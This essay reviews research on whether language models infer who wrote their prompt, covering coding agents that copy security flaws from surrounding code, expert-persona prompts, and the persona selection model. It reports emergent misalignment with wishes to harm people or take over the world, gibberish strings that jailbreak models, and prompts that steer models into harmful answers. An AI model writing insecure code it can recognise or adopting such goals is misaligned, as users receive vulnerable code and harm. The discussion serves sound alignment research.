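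In one set of 96 tasks, the agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they did not need for the task. Sun and colleagues measured the share of new applications that worked and passed all the security tests. Insecure existing applications lowered this share by an average of 3.4 percentage points for GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with a project that contained no other applications, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

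The effect was much larger in 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agents had to use the surrounding code. For the five models tested, the share of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. A reminder to follow good security practice raised these scores to 100% and 68%, which still left a difference of 32 points.

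So when the context contains flaws, the newest models still write worse code than they are capable of writing. They can often recognise that this code is bad. When three agents were asked to review their own insecure code, they found the relevant bug in 64% to 76% of cases.

The middle row of the table distinguishes between the two explanations. Sun and colleagues surrounded the new application with others whose flaws did not apply to it. They also told the agents to follow the existing style, an instruction that had strengthened the effect of relevant flaws. The changes in security were small and inconsistent. When the researchers made the surrounding applications vulnerable to only one type of attack, the agents mostly introduced flaws of that type. This pattern would be expected if the agents were copying flaws, but not if they were inferring that the author was generally careless.

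Even relevant flaws had only a modest effect in the web tasks, so a weak general effect could have gone unnoticed. This is a better defense of the author account than supposing that the inferred programmer is ignorant of just one type of attack, which would be choosing the author to fit the result. Training on good code may also have removed most of a base model's sensitivity to careless authors but left its habit of following examples.

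The agents' explanations also suggest copying. When the researchers asked the agents to explain their insecure code, they cited similar insecure code elsewhere in 75% to 79% of cases. But a model can generate such an explanation by finding a plausible reason in the project afterwards, so the comparison between secure and insecure projects is stronger evidence.

### Professors, experts and irrelevant roles

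A prompt can also describe its author directly. Andreas discusses an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the model answered truthfully about 38% of the time. A prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith", who had thought about them carefully, raised this to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. None of the prompts contained answers to the test questions.

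These results show that the model could give more true answers than it did with the standard prompt, but not that it represented the professor's desire to be truthful. The conspiracy theories made the prompt resemble web pages where false answers are common, so matching the prompt's subject and style would be enough to explain the drop in true answers. The helpful prompt combined the description of the professor with truthful answers to other questions, so we can't tell which part helped.

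In Reynolds and McDonell's translation tests, mentioning a masterful translator helped only the smaller of the two GPT-3 models. Studies of instruction-trained models have also found mixed effects.

*Principled Personas* (2025) reports that telling a model to act as an expert improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. Because this range includes null results, the share of tasks that improved was smaller. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with no significant losses, but playing an expert in a focused area improved its accuracy in only 37% of tasks. For Gemma 2 27B, playing an expert in a very narrow speciality reduced accuracy in 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved. Irrelevant personas often made all the models less accurate.

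Null results from prompts that assign an expert role are not strong evidence against author inference. After instruction training, a model may already continue the text as a competent person would. If it assigned a 95% probability to a competent author before reading the word "expert", the word could raise that probability by at most five percentage points. Describing an expert also can't supply facts that the model hasn't learned.

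The losses are harder to explain. An irrelevant detail about the author shouldn't lower the estimate of what that author knows, and a narrow specialist should know at least as much about the speciality as anyone else.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that suggest a simpler account, in which the word "expert" mainly changes the style of an answer. In a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, persona labels had small and unpredictable effects on multiple-choice accuracy. In the 2026 study PRISM, expert personas helped on tasks that depend on alignment (how well a response fits what people want) but hurt on tasks that require recalling facts. A change in style should help where people judge the manner of a response and do little for factual recall. The losses on factual tasks would still need an explanation, but they count more heavily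 against an account in which the model draws on the expert's knowledge.

### The persona selection model

The most developed theory of this kind concerns the assistant rather than the author of a web page. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one should predict what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant is like. They work at Anthropic and credit earlier writers, including Andreas, with the basic idea.

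If the theory is right, training a model to give output *y* to input *x* should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained only to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. It could also explain why the effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code.

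Suppose that 2% of possible characters are malicious. If malicious characters insert security flaws without being asked 80% of the time, and the others do so 1% of the time, then an unrequested flaw raises the probability of malice from 2% to 62%. If the user asks for the flaw and both kinds of character usually comply, the probability stays at 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from models' activations. In one study, a feature whose strength controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. In another, researchers found a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

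*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims further support for the view that post-training works by choosing a character, because classifiers detected emotion in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of instruction-tuned ones. This shows only that information about emotion is present before post-training, and a model could use that information simply to judge the tone of a text.

Some of the behavioural evidence has equally simple explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that the Assistant draws on human characters, but people wrote most texts about sugar cravings and used the same phrases in them. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This is better evidence, because the model applied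 details of a human salesperson to itself.

### Evidence that complicates the persona model

Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any plausible character. Models that are good at mathematics have written that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that 3 + 5 = 8, then wrote that this was incorrect, and then that it was correct. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, although no character would have a reason to react to them this way.

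Marks and colleagues reply that a network can fail to portray a character well, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may have a scientist in the story state it wrongly. This is reasonable, but it lets a defender of the theory attribute human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to poor execution. Avoiding this requires independent evidence that the network lacks the relevant ability. Such evidence exists for counting the letters in a word, which many models did badly in any role. It is weaker for 3 + 5, since the model had just given the right answer.

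They are also unsure how complete the theory is. At one extreme is the simulator view, in which the network has no goals. At the other extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. In an intermediate view, the network may have a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, for example, this mechanism could learn to pick whichever character holds a user's attention, even though none of the characters wants to keep users engaged.

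One experiment counts against the view that the model is a purely neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one harmless and one about poisoning a city's water, and had the model continue the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability. A coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the message was the user's, so a model that only predicted the text should have stayed near 50%. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text outside its own turns, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues think that more post-training could make the theory less accurate, though they had not noticed this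 during 2025.

### From training to prompts

Much of this evidence comes from changing a model's weights, so it can't show directly what happens when a user changes a prompt. The evidence would carry over to prompts if training on examples had exactly the same effect as conditioning on them. Marks and colleagues consider this equivalence somewhat too strong a claim, partly because post-trained models contain a few features that the base models lack.

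The closest link comes from a 2025 study of persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Marks and colleagues report that training data, system prompts and in-context examples can all strengthen or weaken these vectors, and that the vectors cause the behaviour. Prompts and training therefore seem to act partly through the same representations. But a sycophancy vector might represent flattering text rather than a person who wants to flatter, just as the sentiment neuron might represent favourable wording.

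*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which different characters reacted differently to the same trigger, and the models then behaved more like the character who resembled the Assistant. Results were similar when a system prompt, or a few examples given to a base model, set up another persona. The effect also appeared, though less often, when the trigger came in the first message, so it didn't depend on matching several earlier assistant-like turns. Resemblance between characters evidently affects which behaviour a prompt brings out, but that resemblance could consist of vocabulary and manner of speaking rather than aims.

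The test in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) involves no training. When a prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, susceptible models gave broadly harmful answers to new questions. They did not do so when the prompt presented harmful answers as evidence to consult. Topic or vocabulary alone doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of prompt contained harmful material. Author inference explains it, because earlier answers in a series are evidence about whoever writes the next one, while a document that the writer only consults is not. Task recognition explains it equally well, because a series of harmful answers demonstrates the task of answering harmfully.
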